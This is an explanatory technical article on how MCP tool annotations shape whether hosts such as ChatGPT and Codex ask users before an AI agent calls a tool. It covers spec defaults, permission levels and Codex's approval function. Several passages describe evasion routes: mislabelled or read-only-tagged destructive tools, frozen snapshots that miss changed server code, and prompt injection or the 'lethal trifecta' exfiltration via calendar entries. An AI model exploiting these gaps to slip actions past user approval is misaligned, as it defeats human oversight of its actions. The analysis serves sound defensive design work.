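# How AI applications use MCP tool hints when deciding whether to ask the user

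## What the hints say and what a host has to decide

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open protocol that connects applications built on large language models to outside data and tools. A company can write one MCP server for its product and offer the product's functions to ChatGPT, VS Code, Claude and other applications that support the protocol. The server may send a few optional labels with each function, for instance that it only reads data or that it may delete data. When the model requests a function call, the application has to decide whether to go ahead or ask the user first, and it can use the labels in that decision or ignore them.

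The Model Context Protocol overview uses "host" for the application that runs the model, such as a chat app or a code editor, and "server" for a program that offers data and tools. The host contains a "client", which communicates with the server. Much of the specification sets rules for clients, but since the client is part of the host, the rules about approval apply in practice to the host.

### An assistant tidies an issue tracker

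Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy the team's issue tracker. The host is already connected to the tracker's MCP server. It sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back a list of tools, each with a name, a description, an input schema and perhaps some hints. The host passes the descriptions to the model, which picks `search_issues` and supplies the arguments, such as the words "login error". The host sends the tool name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request, the server runs the search, and the host passes the result back to the model.

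The search finds several duplicates, and the model picks `add_comment` to link them to each other. Then it finds a test project that nobody has touched for two years and picks `delete_project`. The project is still intact, because the model's choice is only a request and the host has not yet sent it. The host can now show an approval prompt, a dialog in which the user allows or refuses the call. If the user refuses, the server never receives the call.

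A host that prompts for every call would interrupt this job dozens of times, mostly for searches, and a user who has clicked "allow" thirty times is unlikely to read the next dialog carefully. But if the host never prompted, it would delete the project without the user's approval. The hints can help a host distinguish the searches from the deletion before it makes the call.

### The four hints and their defaults

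Hints travel in the tool list, next to the tool's name. For the search tool the entry might contain this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_issues",
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

The schema reference of the Model Context Protocol (2025) defines four true-or-false hints and a default for each. (A fifth annotation, `title`, is only a display name.)

| Hint | If true | If false | If absent |
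|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | Counts as false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite data | The tool only adds | Counts as true |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeat call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeat may have a further effect | Counts as false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory store does | Counts as true |

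`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have a meaning only where `readOnlyHint` is false.

A host should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data and may reach outside systems, because each missing hint has a default value. `readOnlyHint` defaults to false, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningful, and `destructiveHint` defaults to true. `openWorldHint` defaults to true regardless of the other hints. Even the specification's sample tool `get_current_time`, which returns the server's time, counts as destructive because it has no annotations. If a tool sets only some hints, the defaults still apply to the rest. A tool with only `readOnlyHint: false` still counts as destructive, and a tool with only `readOnlyHint: true` still counts as open-world.

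Each hint defaults to the more cautious of its two values. A host should already assume that a tool may be destructive, so a server that sends `destructiveHint: true` adds no information. Any hint that differs from its default gives the host a reason to prompt the user less. A false hint can therefore do harm mainly by making a tool look safer than it is, so a host needs some reason to trust the server before acting on a hint.

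Hints can also be lost or added by accident. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025; last updated October 2026), a guide by a developer of the Kubernetes MCP Server, gives an example from version 1 of the official Python development kit. That version accepts a hint spelled `read_only_hint` without an error but sends it under a key that hosts do not recognise, so the tool arrives unannotated even though its author labelled it. The Go kit always sends `readOnlyHint`, so an author who sets only a title also sends an explicit `readOnlyHint: false`. Under the specification, a missing `readOnlyHint` means the same as false, so the extra value matters only in a host that treats the two differently.

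`openWorldHint` is the hardest of the four to set correctly, because the boundary of a "closed" domain depends on what one counts as external. Nuri labels a tool that lists software releases on a Kubernetes cluster as open-world, since the cluster is an external system, but calls this a judgement call. Under OpenAI's reference for plugin developers, a private workspace is not open-world merely because another company hosts it. A team's issue tracker is a similar borderline case. The sample tools below follow OpenAI's reading and treat the tracker as closed, though a tracker that accepts reports from the public can contain text from strangers.

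### What the specification requires of a host

The newest revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, rebuilt much of the protocol's infrastructure. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes and twelve minor ones, but none concerns the hints or the rules on consent. Nuri also found the same annotations with the same defaults in October 2026.

The only binding rule about hints in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The rules about the user are recommendations that use SHOULD instead of MUST, which in technical standards means an implementer may depart from them for good reason. There should always be a human who can deny a tool call. Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, show visibly when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. The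 tools page in the protocol's previous revision has the full list of security recommendations for clients, which includes asking for confirmation on sensitive operations, checking results before they reach the model, and keeping a log. Clients should also show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, so that the user can notice if private data is about to go to someone else's server.

The Model Context Protocol overview appears to go further, saying that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Read literally, that would rule out auto-approval, even for a search. But this "must" has no formal force, because it is in lower case and the page gives key words that force only in capitals. The sentence is also listed under principles that, the page says, the protocol itself cannot enforce. Nor does it specify when the user must consent. A host's maker can argue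 that users who installed a server, or turned on a setting that lets read-only tools run, have consented in advance to a whole class of calls. The protocol's maintainers seem to accept something like this, since their own account of the hints says a host may, for example, skip the confirmation dialog when a tool has `readOnlyHint: true`.

The specification leaves much to the host. It does not mandate any particular way of interacting with the user, explain how to decide whether a server is trusted, or define a sensitive operation. Its pages on tools also don't limit how long an approval may last. The July revision removed one natural limit, the session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that each request is now independent and that the protocol no longer has sessions. When a host offers to remember an approval "for this session", the host itself defines the session,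 and two hosts may define it differently.

### The dispute over what an untrusted hint is worth

The hints entered the specification with the revision of 26 March 2025, through a proposal listed as pull request 185 in the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, names Basil Hosmer of Anthropic as the proposal's author. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the two creators of MCP, said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable".

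Hosmer went further than the question and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the harmless-looking `title`, and especially those that describe what a tool does. On this view, the hints were only meant to be useful with servers the user already trusts, where a truthful hint lets the client skip a prompt.

Spahr-Summers's doubt still partly applies, because a host that fully trusts a server has less need of prompts, and a host that does not trust it may not use the hints. That leaves servers whose makers are honest but whose tools can still do damage if the model picks the wrong one, such as an issue tracker's official server. Users don't suspect its makers of mislabelling `delete_project`, but they still want to see the dialog because the model is the likely source of error.

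Under the compromise adopted in the specification, every annotation is a hint, hosts must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each host decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. The schema reference includes a softer version of Hosmer's position, advising that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for the TypeScript development kit, repeats that advice. Neither document explains how a host can tell which servers are untrusted.

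### The maintainers' account of March 2026

A year later, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), published on the Model Context Protocol blog on 16 March, looked at how hosts had used this freedom. The post, which also records the exchange between Spahr-Summers and Hosmer, pairs each hint with something a host could do: skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry an idempotent call after a failure, and check the output of an open-world tool for untrusted content. `openWorldHint` therefore matters after a call as well as before it.

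At the time, hosts most often used the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Other uses were rare. No host let users filter tools by their hints, and none displayed the hints in the approval prompt. GitHub's server offered a mode that exposed only read-only tools, and about 17% of its users switched it on. Most hosts treated a server as trusted once it was installed, so they trusted a label equally whether it came from a company's internal server or a stranger's server on the internet, although the compromise had allowed for different levels of trust.

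Hungerford and colleagues also admit that hosts vary in how strictly they honour the cautious defaults. In an earlier draft, which Dumbris quotes, they wrote more bluntly that many hosts "don't actually follow the worst-case presumption". Dumbris has an interest in the complaint because he develops a proxy that sits between hosts and servers and fills such gaps, but he is quoting the maintainers' own words. Hungerford and colleagues partly attribute the uneven uptake to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels than the protocol has.

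Hints also have limits that matter when comparing hosts. A server can send `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool that deletes files. Hints don't help a model resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. And each hint describes a single tool, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. In the issue-tracker example, `search_issues` reads private reports, a tool that fetches web pages brings in a stranger's text, and a tool that sends email can carry the reports away, even though all three tools could have accurate hints.

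Several proposals would add to the vocabulary, for example with labels for sensitive data. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to review them, with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI, but the group's recommendations are not binding. By October, according to Nuri, none of the proposed hints had become part of the protocol, but use of the existing ones had grown. Most of the hosts he checked now used `readOnlyHint` to skip the prompt, none acted on `idempotentHint` by default, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories required annotations before listing a server.

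### The decision as a function

A host's choice for a given call depends on four inputs:

*outcome = f(hints, trust in the server, settings, remembered approvals)*

The outcome is to run the call, to ask the user or to refuse. Some hosts add the option of handing the question to an automatic reviewer, a separate model that answers in the user's place. A host that kept closely to the specification could compute the function like this:

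1. If the user or an administrator has blocked the tool, refuse.
2. If the server is not trusted, discard its hints and use the defaults. If it is trusted, keep the hints and fill any gaps with the defaults.
3. If the tool now counts as read-only, run the call.
4. If an allowlist or a remembered approval covers the call, run it. Otherwise ask.

Nothing obliges a host to work this way, and real hosts depart from it at every step.

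If a host reacts only to an explicit `true` and ignores the defaults, it treats an unannotated tool as safer than the specification intends. Nuri gives the example of VS Code, which offers a review of a tool's output only when `openWorldHint` is explicitly true. The hints also apply to a whole tool rather than to individual calls. The specification's sample tool `execute_sql`, for example, runs whatever query the model writes, so the same label has to cover a query that counts rows and one that drops a table. Nuri advises server authors to split such tools in two. A draft proposal on the interest group's agenda would instead add a check just before the call.

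Users usually decide whether to trust a server once, when they install it. Settings give them finer control through permission levels, which determine the kinds of call that cause a prompt, and allowlists of named tools. Nuri describes the user's own permission rules as taking precedence over the hints, which makes sense because those rules are a better guide to what the user wants. A host still has to decide what happens when a broad permission such as "allow everything from this server" covers a tool with `destructiveHint: true`.

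A host that remembers approvals has to decide which tool each one covers. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool names are unique only within one server, and hosts should not tell servers apart by the names servers give themselves. An approval stored only under the name `search` could therefore cover tools from two servers. If a user approved a tool when it was marked read-only, and the server later sends the same name with different hints or none, the host must also decide whether the old approval still holds.

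### Seven sample tools

If a host trusts the server and applies the defaults, the three hints that affect approval give six cases. A read-only tool is either closed-world or open-world. A tool that is not read-only is either additive or destructive, and either closed-world or open-world. Six of the invented tools below cover these cases, and `purge_cache` has contradictory hints. None of the tools sets `idempotentHint`. A dash below means the server does not send a hint.

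| Tool | What it does | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | How it counts under the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Searches the team's tracker | true | – | false | Read-only, closed |
| `fetch_page` | Retrieves a web page | true | – | true | Read-only, open-world |
| `add_comment` | Adds a comment to an issue | false | false | false | Additive, closed |
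| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address | false | false | true | Additive, open-world |
| `delete_project` | Deletes a project and its issues | false | true | false | Destructive, closed |
| `sync_data` | Copies records between two systems | – | – | – | Destructive, open-world |
| `purge_cache` | Empties a store of temporary files | true | true | – | Read-only, open-world |

Some of these labels are accurate but still poor guides to risk. `send_email` is not destructive, because it overwrites nothing, but nobody can take the message back. Dumbris describes proposals for separate hints on whether an action can be undone and whether it sends data out, and `send_email` would need both. `fetch_page` changes nothing, but the page may contain an attacker's instructions, and the URL the model requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

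`sync_data` tests whether a host applies the defaults at all. The tool may be harmless, but the host cannot verify this. With `purge_cache`, the order of the checks matters. Read strictly, the specification gives `destructiveHint` no meaning when `readOnlyHint` is true, so a host that checks `readOnlyHint` first will run the tool without a prompt, while one that checks `destructiveHint` first will ask the user.

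## ChatGPT: from a read or write label to permission levels

ChatGPT originally ran MCP tools marked `readOnlyHint: true` without asking the user, and asked before running any other. Since June 2026, whether it asks has depended mainly on a permission level that the user or an administrator selects. One level keeps the old distinction between reading and writing. The default level depends instead on whether an action is "low-risk", a term OpenAI has not defined precisely enough for a server's author to predict when ChatGPT will ask. ChatGPT's code is not public, so the evidence comes from OpenAI's documentation and from people who build servers.

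In OpenAI's terms, an "app" (formerly a "connector") links ChatGPT to an outside service, and the app's tools are called "actions". A "plugin" is an installable package that may contain apps, and a "workspace" is the shared account of a company or school.

### Developer mode in September 2025

Developer mode, which OpenAI released in September 2025, let users connect ChatGPT to any remote MCP server and use all its tools, including those that change data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT follows `readOnlyHint`, treats any tool without that hint as a write action, and asks the user to confirm write actions by default. The user can expand a call to see its full input, in line with the specification's advice to show inputs before sending them.

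The rule does not include the other three hints. `add_comment` and `delete_project` both count as writes, so they trigger the same prompt. The rule is also the same for every server. Once a user has connected a server, ChatGPT acts on its `readOnlyHint`, which fits the protocol maintainers' later observation that most hosts trusted any server the user had installed.

ChatGPT treated a missing hint as "write", so it labelled read-only tools as write tools if their authors had never set any hints. In *Quick Fix*, the developer Nick Taylor describes a server for the blogging site dev.to whose tools only fetch articles, comments, tags and user profiles. ChatGPT showed every one of them as a write tool. A colleague pointed Taylor to the annotations, and after Taylor added `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true` to each tool, the labels changed to read-only. The before and after screenshots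 were taken about fifteen minutes apart on the evening of 10 September 2025. `openWorldHint` already defaults to true, so `readOnlyHint` almost certainly caused the change. The fault lay in the server's missing annotations, and ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI had documented.

Users could reduce the number of prompts by letting ChatGPT remember their approval or refusal of a tool for the rest of a conversation. The prompts returned if they started a new conversation or refreshed the page. OpenAI advised users to save an approval only for an application they knew and trusted, since ChatGPT would then send further writes without showing them to the user first.

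Many users wanted more control over when ChatGPT asked for confirmation. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who ran database queries through ChatGPT called the constant confirmations a "usability blocker" and asked for approvals that lasted across conversations. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions* describes a user who updated the status, sprint and estimates of Notion work items through ChatGPT and had to approve the same kind of change every time. The user wanted ChatGPT to treat these edits differently from deletions, external sharing and payments. `destructiveHint` can express part of that difference, but the documented rule did not use it.

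### The permission levels of June 2026

OpenAI introduced app permissions on 8 June 2026, replacing an older setting called "Action consent". According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu*, administrators could choose among options such as "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions", which was the default. Under "Important actions", ChatGPT read from apps automatically but asked before taking an action that might have significant effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* for the same month, users with personal accounts could also set one preference for all apps and a different one for a single app.

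OpenAI later replaced the levels' June names, which described what would cause a prompt, with names that describe what can run without one. The table follows OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, but the pairing with the June names is inferred from the descriptions.

| Current level | Apparent June name | What runs without a prompt | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Nothing, not even a read | General default or a single app |
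| Allow read actions | Any changes | Reads | General default or a single app |
| Allow low-risk actions | Important actions | Reads and low-risk changes | General default or a single app; applies if no other setting overrides it |
| Allow all actions | – | Every supported action | Some individual apps or connected accounts only |

The standard menus for a whole account or workspace do not include "Allow all actions", though some existing workspace policies may differ. OpenAI labels that level "Elevated risk", a term it uses for features whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

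A setting for one connected account overrides the general default for that account only. Someone with a work mailbox and a private mailbox in the same app can have ChatGPT ask for permission in one but not the other. Members of a managed workspace may not have this choice, because the administrator's policy governs their prompts. Workspace Agents, which colleagues build and share within a company, follow separate approval settings that the agent's builder chooses.

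OpenAI's documents do not fully agree on whether the old rule still applies. The *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), published in the same month as the new controls, tells companies that "Write operations are designed to always require explicit user confirmation". Yet it also describes settings under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions, or allows broader use without that limit, so a low-risk write could run automatically. The help pages are probably the better guide, since they describe the menu that users see.

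The developer mode page also still gives the 2025 rule. But for custom servers, OpenAI's help page *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation depending on the app's permissions and the context of the action. Users no longer need to turn on developer mode before adding a server through the Plugins page, but they must accept a risk warning for each server. The two pages also differ on who may use write tools. According to the developer mode page, Plus and Pro subscribers can use developer mode with full read and write support. The help page limits full support to Business, Enterprise and Education customers and gives Pro users only read and fetch access.

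### Saved approvals now cover more than one tool

Users can also change the permission level from the approval prompt. Besides options to refuse or allow the current call, the prompt may offer "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the call and lets future low-risk actions run through the same connected account. Users with eligible personal accounts may also see "Always allow", which OpenAI says permits supported future actions without repeated prompts.

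Both options are broader than the approval remembered in developer mode, which covered a single tool and ended with the conversation. The description of "Always allow" limits it to a connected account but not to the tool in the dialog. As documented, if a user chooses "Always allow" on a prompt for `add_comment`, meaning to approve only comments, that choice could also let `delete_project` run later without a prompt, unless one of OpenAI's safety checks intervenes.

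ChatGPT does not offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission for members of managed workspaces, automatically available connections, or actions that need additional safety review. A saved approval does not override workspace restrictions, the permissions the outside service grants, or OpenAI's safety protections.

### Some calls are refused without a prompt

ChatGPT may refuse a call outright at any permission level. OpenAI repeatedly warns users of this but does not list the actions that may be refused. For custom servers, OpenAI says that "some especially risky actions may be blocked" instead of going to the user for approval. Whether ChatGPT asks the user about a sensitive action or refuses it can also depend on which version of ChatGPT they are using.

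A refusal of this kind is hard to distinguish from an error. The thread *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server* describes a server whose read and write tools worked in Claude and Copilot. In a ChatGPT Business workspace, the read tools worked, but every write failed before reaching the server, with a message that OpenAI's safety checks had blocked it. A support reply signed "Smith" suggested that ChatGPT might have judged the actions especially risky, and asked for a ticket number and the tools' metadata. It would be odd, though, for ChatGPT to judge every write tool on a server that way. Another participant thought that a published app configured to allow writes should probably work. The thread does not establish whether the cause was a deliberate refusal, a workspace setting or an error.

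### How ChatGPT decides that an action is low-risk

OpenAI says an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an email or comment, changing sharing settings, making a purchase, sharing health or financial data, and "creating, editing, or deleting a file or record". The last example covers most of what a write tool can do. The listed actions are probably risky only in some cases, and whether one needs review depends on the details of the call. If they always counted as high-risk, "Allow low-risk actions" would let few writes through and would differ little from "Allow read actions".

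The help page says that ChatGPT evaluates actions against the app's capabilities, the outside service's permissions, workspace policies and safety protections. The page does not mention hints, and OpenAI's documents do not say whether ChatGPT uses them when judging whether an action is low-risk.

The documentation for developers suggests that they might. OpenAI's *Plugins* describes `destructiveHint` as a way to tell the host "to elicit explicit approval first", and `openWorldHint` as a prompt to summarise an action's impact before asking. The same collection requires developers to label any tool that sends data outside as a write action, so that ChatGPT can request confirmation or run the action in preview mode. But directly below the definitions comes a sentence that hints "only influence how ChatGPT or Codex frames the tool call to the user". On a narrow reading, a hint could change the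 wording of the dialog without affecting whether the dialog appears. The narrow reading sits badly with the definition of `destructiveHint` just above it, and OpenAI does not resolve the conflict. (Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has public code in which one can check the rule.)

OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises authors to set `destructiveHint: false` on write tools that do not delete or overwrite data, and `openWorldHint: false` on those that stay within the user's account. The page is mainly about helping the model pick the right tool and does not state that these values reduce confirmation prompts, though the advice would make sense if they did.

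In another forum thread, *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer asked why ChatGPT showed a confirmation form for every call, although the app had only read-only tools and OpenAI's metadata listed them as such. Someone apparently from OpenAI, who wrote "we're working on tuning this model", replied that read-only status does not automatically exempt a tool from confirmation. A model decides when to show the form based on the whole conversation, because even a read can leak data to the server that receives the request. The person added that this model was deliberately cautious because most ChatGPT users know little about the risks of connecting AI to other services.

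That account is plausible because the hints alone cannot distinguish the cases OpenAI describes. A search for "login error" and a search for a patient's name and diagnosis can use the same tool with the same `readOnlyHint: true`, but only the second sends health data to a server. No MCP hint identifies a purchase either. To recognise these cases, ChatGPT has to use the arguments, the conversation or the tool's description. The hints may also be an input, but nothing OpenAI has published shows how much they affect the decision.

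### What a workspace administrator can control

Companies and schools can restrict an action before ChatGPT decides whether to ask the user about it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes three controls. Role access determines who can use an app, action controls determine what the app can do, and permissions determine when ChatGPT asks the user. If an administrator has switched off `delete_project`, ChatGPT can't use it at any permission level.

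For apps that support action controls, administrators can enable all read actions, all write actions, or individual actions in either group. They can also choose whether to enable all actions the app adds later, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions until someone has reviewed them. Disabling new actions does not affect existing ones. According to OpenAI's description, the choice of groups also sets the default for new actions, so if an administrator enables both reads and writes, any action the app adds later is enabled by default.

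OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT sorts an app's actions into the two groups. For MCP servers, it probably uses `readOnlyHint`, given the rule in developer mode. If so, the hint can determine whether a tool is available at all. Under "Only enable new read actions", a new tool that its author wrongly marked read-only would become available without anyone in the company reviewing it.

ChatGPT treats custom MCP servers more strictly. When an administrator approves one for a workspace, ChatGPT stores what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. If the server's developer later changes the tools, the workspace keeps the old definitions until an administrator refreshes the list and publishes the update. ChatGPT shows the old and new versions of changed actions for comparison, and leaves new actions disabled by default.

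The snapshot prevents a server from getting one set of definitions approved and then replacing them unnoticed. OpenAI's description mentions tools and inputs but not hints. However, for servers that a user connects directly, OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* tells developers to select "Refresh" after changing annotations and then start a new conversation. Relabelling `delete_project` as read-only should therefore not change ChatGPT's behaviour straight away. For plugins in the public directory, OpenAI instead reviews tool updates continuously.

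The server's code can change even when the tool's definition is frozen. A developer can make `search_issues` delete something without changing its name, inputs or hints, and the snapshot will still match. Legitimate updates can also cause problems. If a developer changes a tool's required inputs, calls may fail until an administrator refreshes the list, though adding an optional input usually causes no trouble. ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator that a review is due or tell the user that an outdated snapshot may have caused an error.

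Administrators can also restrict the arguments of a call. In OpenAI's example, an email tool's recipient field accepts only addresses in the company's domain. The model receives the restriction before it attempts a call, so it can explain the limit to the user. Hints can't express such a rule because each one applies to the whole tool.

### Read-only tools that still caused prompts

Several server authors reported that ChatGPT asked for approval before calling tools they had labelled correctly. *MCP Annotations Being Ignored* describes setting `readOnlyHint` to true, and then also setting `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to false. ChatGPT still asked before each call, and the call details showed a "write" badge. A second user confirmed the same behaviour with the same three values. In *Feature Request*, a ChatGPT Business customer complained that the interface had started to describe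 query-only tools as write tools and to ask about every call.

These users say only that the change was recent. None of them mentions the permission levels, and the Business customer saw no way to override the prompts, so the reports probably predate June 2026. OpenAI does not explain the change in either thread.

*Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)* comes closest to identifying a cause. Its author maintained a server for a client's Business workspace. The client had used the server since the beta of custom connectors without any permission prompts for its read-only tools. Then ChatGPT began asking for permission, in a way the author called haphazard. Another user had solved a similar problem by adding `destructiveHint: false` to the read-only tool, deleting the server from ChatGPT and adding it again.

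That user changed two things, and either could have fixed the problem. If adding `destructiveHint: false` helped, ChatGPT was departing from the specification, which gives that hint no meaning for a read-only tool. But *MCP Annotations Being Ignored* reports that setting the same value had not helped. Deleting and re-adding the server therefore looks like the more important step, because it makes ChatGPT read the tool list again. An outdated copy of the list would explain a "write" badge on any tool whose developer added the hints after connecting the server.

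This explanation is less convincing for the client whose read-only tools had run without prompts for a long time. In that case, ChatGPT's behaviour changed while the server, as far as the author reports, stayed the same, which suggests a change on OpenAI's side. The model that judges context could explain the haphazard prompts. It explains the badge less well, because the model could trigger a prompt for a read as a precaution without the interface labelling it a write. The reported badges are more likely due to a fault in ChatGPT, though OpenAI has not confirmed one.

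A better documented fault affected Android. *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* describes a mapping app with a tool called `delete_zone`, correctly labelled as destructive. ChatGPT on the web and on iOS showed a confirmation dialog every time, and the server's log for 15 May 2026 records a successful deletion after approval. On two Android phones, no dialog appeared and the call never reached the server. Sometimes ChatGPT reported that OpenAI's safety controls had blocked a call. A harmless test tool with similar hints failed the same way, but the Dropbox app on the same device showed its dialog normally.

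"Mark G.", who answered for OpenAI's support team, thought the problem was probably in how the Android app handled confirmations for destructive tools, and asked the developer to keep `destructiveHint: true` for the real deletion. Support later escalated the case. Removing the hint might have hidden the fault, but it would have mislabelled a tool that deletes data. According to the thread, a tool called `create_map` could run on Android without a dialog. If it was labelled as a write, ChatGPT was already letting some writes run without asking the user in May, before OpenAI announced the new levels.

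### The seven sample tools in ChatGPT

The table applies the documented rules to the sample tools. It assumes that the permission levels use `readOnlyHint` to distinguish reads from writes, as developer mode does. "Unclear" means that OpenAI's documents are not enough to determine the outcome.

| Tool | Developer mode, 2025 rule | Allow read actions | Allow low-risk actions (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
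| `search_issues` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `fetch_page` | Runs | Runs | Probably runs |
| `add_comment` | Asks | Asks | Unclear |
| `send_email` | Asks | Asks | Probably asks, may refuse |
| `delete_project` | Asks | Asks | Probably asks, may refuse |
| `sync_data` | Asks | Asks | Unclear |
| `purge_cache` | Runs | Probably runs | Unclear |

"Always ask" would prompt the user for all seven, and "Allow all actions" would let all seven run. The safety checks can still refuse a call under either setting. If the forum reply about context still holds, even `search_issues` may sometimes cause a prompt at the middle levels.

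`fetch_page` is less clearly a "read" tool than `search_issues`. OpenAI reserves `readOnlyHint: true` for tools that do not send data outside the conversation. An ordinary fetch probably counts as a read, but fetching an address that contains a customer's details would be the kind of leak the forum reply described.

`delete_zone` is a close precedent for `delete_project`. It had the same three hint values, and ChatGPT asked the user every time on the web and iOS. `send_email` matches one of OpenAI's examples of a riskier action, even though its `destructiveHint` is false. `add_comment` is harder to classify because its hints are the mildest a write tool can have, but sending a comment is also one of those examples. ChatGPT may treat a note on an internal issue as low-risk, but not a comment containing salary data.

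`sync_data` has no hints, so ChatGPT should at least treat it as a write. If ChatGPT also applied the specification's other defaults when judging whether the call is low-risk, it would probably ask the user. If it relied on the tool's description and arguments instead, the missing hints might matter little.

`purge_cache` is labeled both read-only and destructive. Under the earlier rules, developer mode checked only `readOnlyHint`, so the tool would run without asking the user. According to OpenAI's current reference, `destructiveHint` also signals a need for approval, but the reference doesn't specify which hint prevails when both are true. An administrator who doesn't want to depend on how ChatGPT resolves the conflict can switch the action off.

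## Codex: the approval rule in its source code

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a terminal, in a code editor or as a desktop app, and can call tools from MCP servers and from apps the user has linked to ChatGPT. Its public source code contains the rule for when it asks for approval. In the default mode, Codex asks before calling a tool that has `destructiveHint: true`, or that has both `readOnlyHint: false` and `openWorldHint: true`. During 2026, Codex seems to have changed how it treats tools without hints. Early in the year it ran them without asking, but by spring users were reporting failures that suggest it had started to ask.

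Most of Codex's own work is running shell commands and editing files, which are governed by two controls other than the hints. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what a command can do, and an approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask the user. The sandbox helps little with a remote MCP server. If Codex calls the issue tracker's server to delete a project, the deletion happens on the tracker's machines, and a sandbox on the user's laptop can't prevent it. Codex can only withhold the call, and it uses the hints to decide whether to do so.

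### The function before and after February 2026

The central check is a short function called `requires_mcp_tool_approval`, which receives a tool's hints and returns yes or no. It distinguishes three states for each hint: true, false and absent. In the versions from early 2026, it tests each hint for one explicit value and never fills a gap with the specification's default. In plain logic, the older version was:

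```
Ask if   readOnlyHint is false
         and (destructiveHint is true or openWorldHint is true)
```

Other hints could make Codex ask the user for approval only if the server also sent `readOnlyHint: false`. Codex therefore ran a tool without asking if its only hint was `destructiveHint: true`.

OpenAI replaced this version with change #12353, which *Commit graph* (2026), a log of the repository's history, places at about 20 February 2026:

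```
Ask if   destructiveHint is true
         or (readOnlyHint is false and openWorldHint is true)
```

Codex now requires approval for any tool explicitly labelled destructive, whatever its other hints are. A revised test in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* shows that this is intentional. The test covers a tool with all three hints set to true. It used to expect no prompt because the tool was read-only, and it now expects one.

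Codex treats the combination of read-only and destructive labels on a tool like `purge_cache` as a reason to ask the user, although the specification gives the destructive label no meaning on a read-only tool. This rule is more useful against honest mistakes than deliberate evasion. For example, an author might copy `readOnlyHint: true` from one tool to the next and forget to remove it from the one that deletes things. Vaughan, in *The Writes Mode*, one of a series of independent guides to Codex, explains that the rule stops a tool from getting past the check by declaring itself both read-only and destructive, but a server author trying to avoid the check would leave out the destructive label.

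Three hints with three states each give 27 combinations. The table groups them into nine rows, one for each pair of `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` values. Each number is how many of the three `openWorldHint` states lead to a row's tools needing approval under the rule. 3 means always, 0 means never, and 1 means only when `openWorldHint` is true. The last column shows the simpler rule ChatGPT's developer mode followed in 2025, which was to ask unless the tool was marked read-only.

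| `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | Before #12353 | After #12353 | Ask unless read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| true | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| false | absent | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| absent | true | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| absent | false | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total of 27** | | **5** | **11** | **18** |

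The February change added six combinations and removed none. All six have `destructiveHint: true` together with a `readOnlyHint` that is true or absent.

The newer rule still differs from the simpler one in 13 cases. It requires approval in three cases where the simpler rule would let the call run, all involving read-only tools that also carry a destructive label. In the other ten, it lets the call run where the simpler rule would require approval. Six of those ten have no `readOnlyHint`. The other four have `readOnlyHint: false`, so the server has stated that the tool may change something, but neither of the other hints is true.

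These counts don't measure how often users see a prompt, because the combinations are not equally common. The combination with no hints is only one of 27, but it covers every tool whose author set none.

### Missing hints in the function and in the code around it

The function does not require approval for a tool with no hints, because `destructiveHint` is not true and `readOnlyHint` is not explicitly false. Under the specification's cautious defaults, the same tool would require approval.

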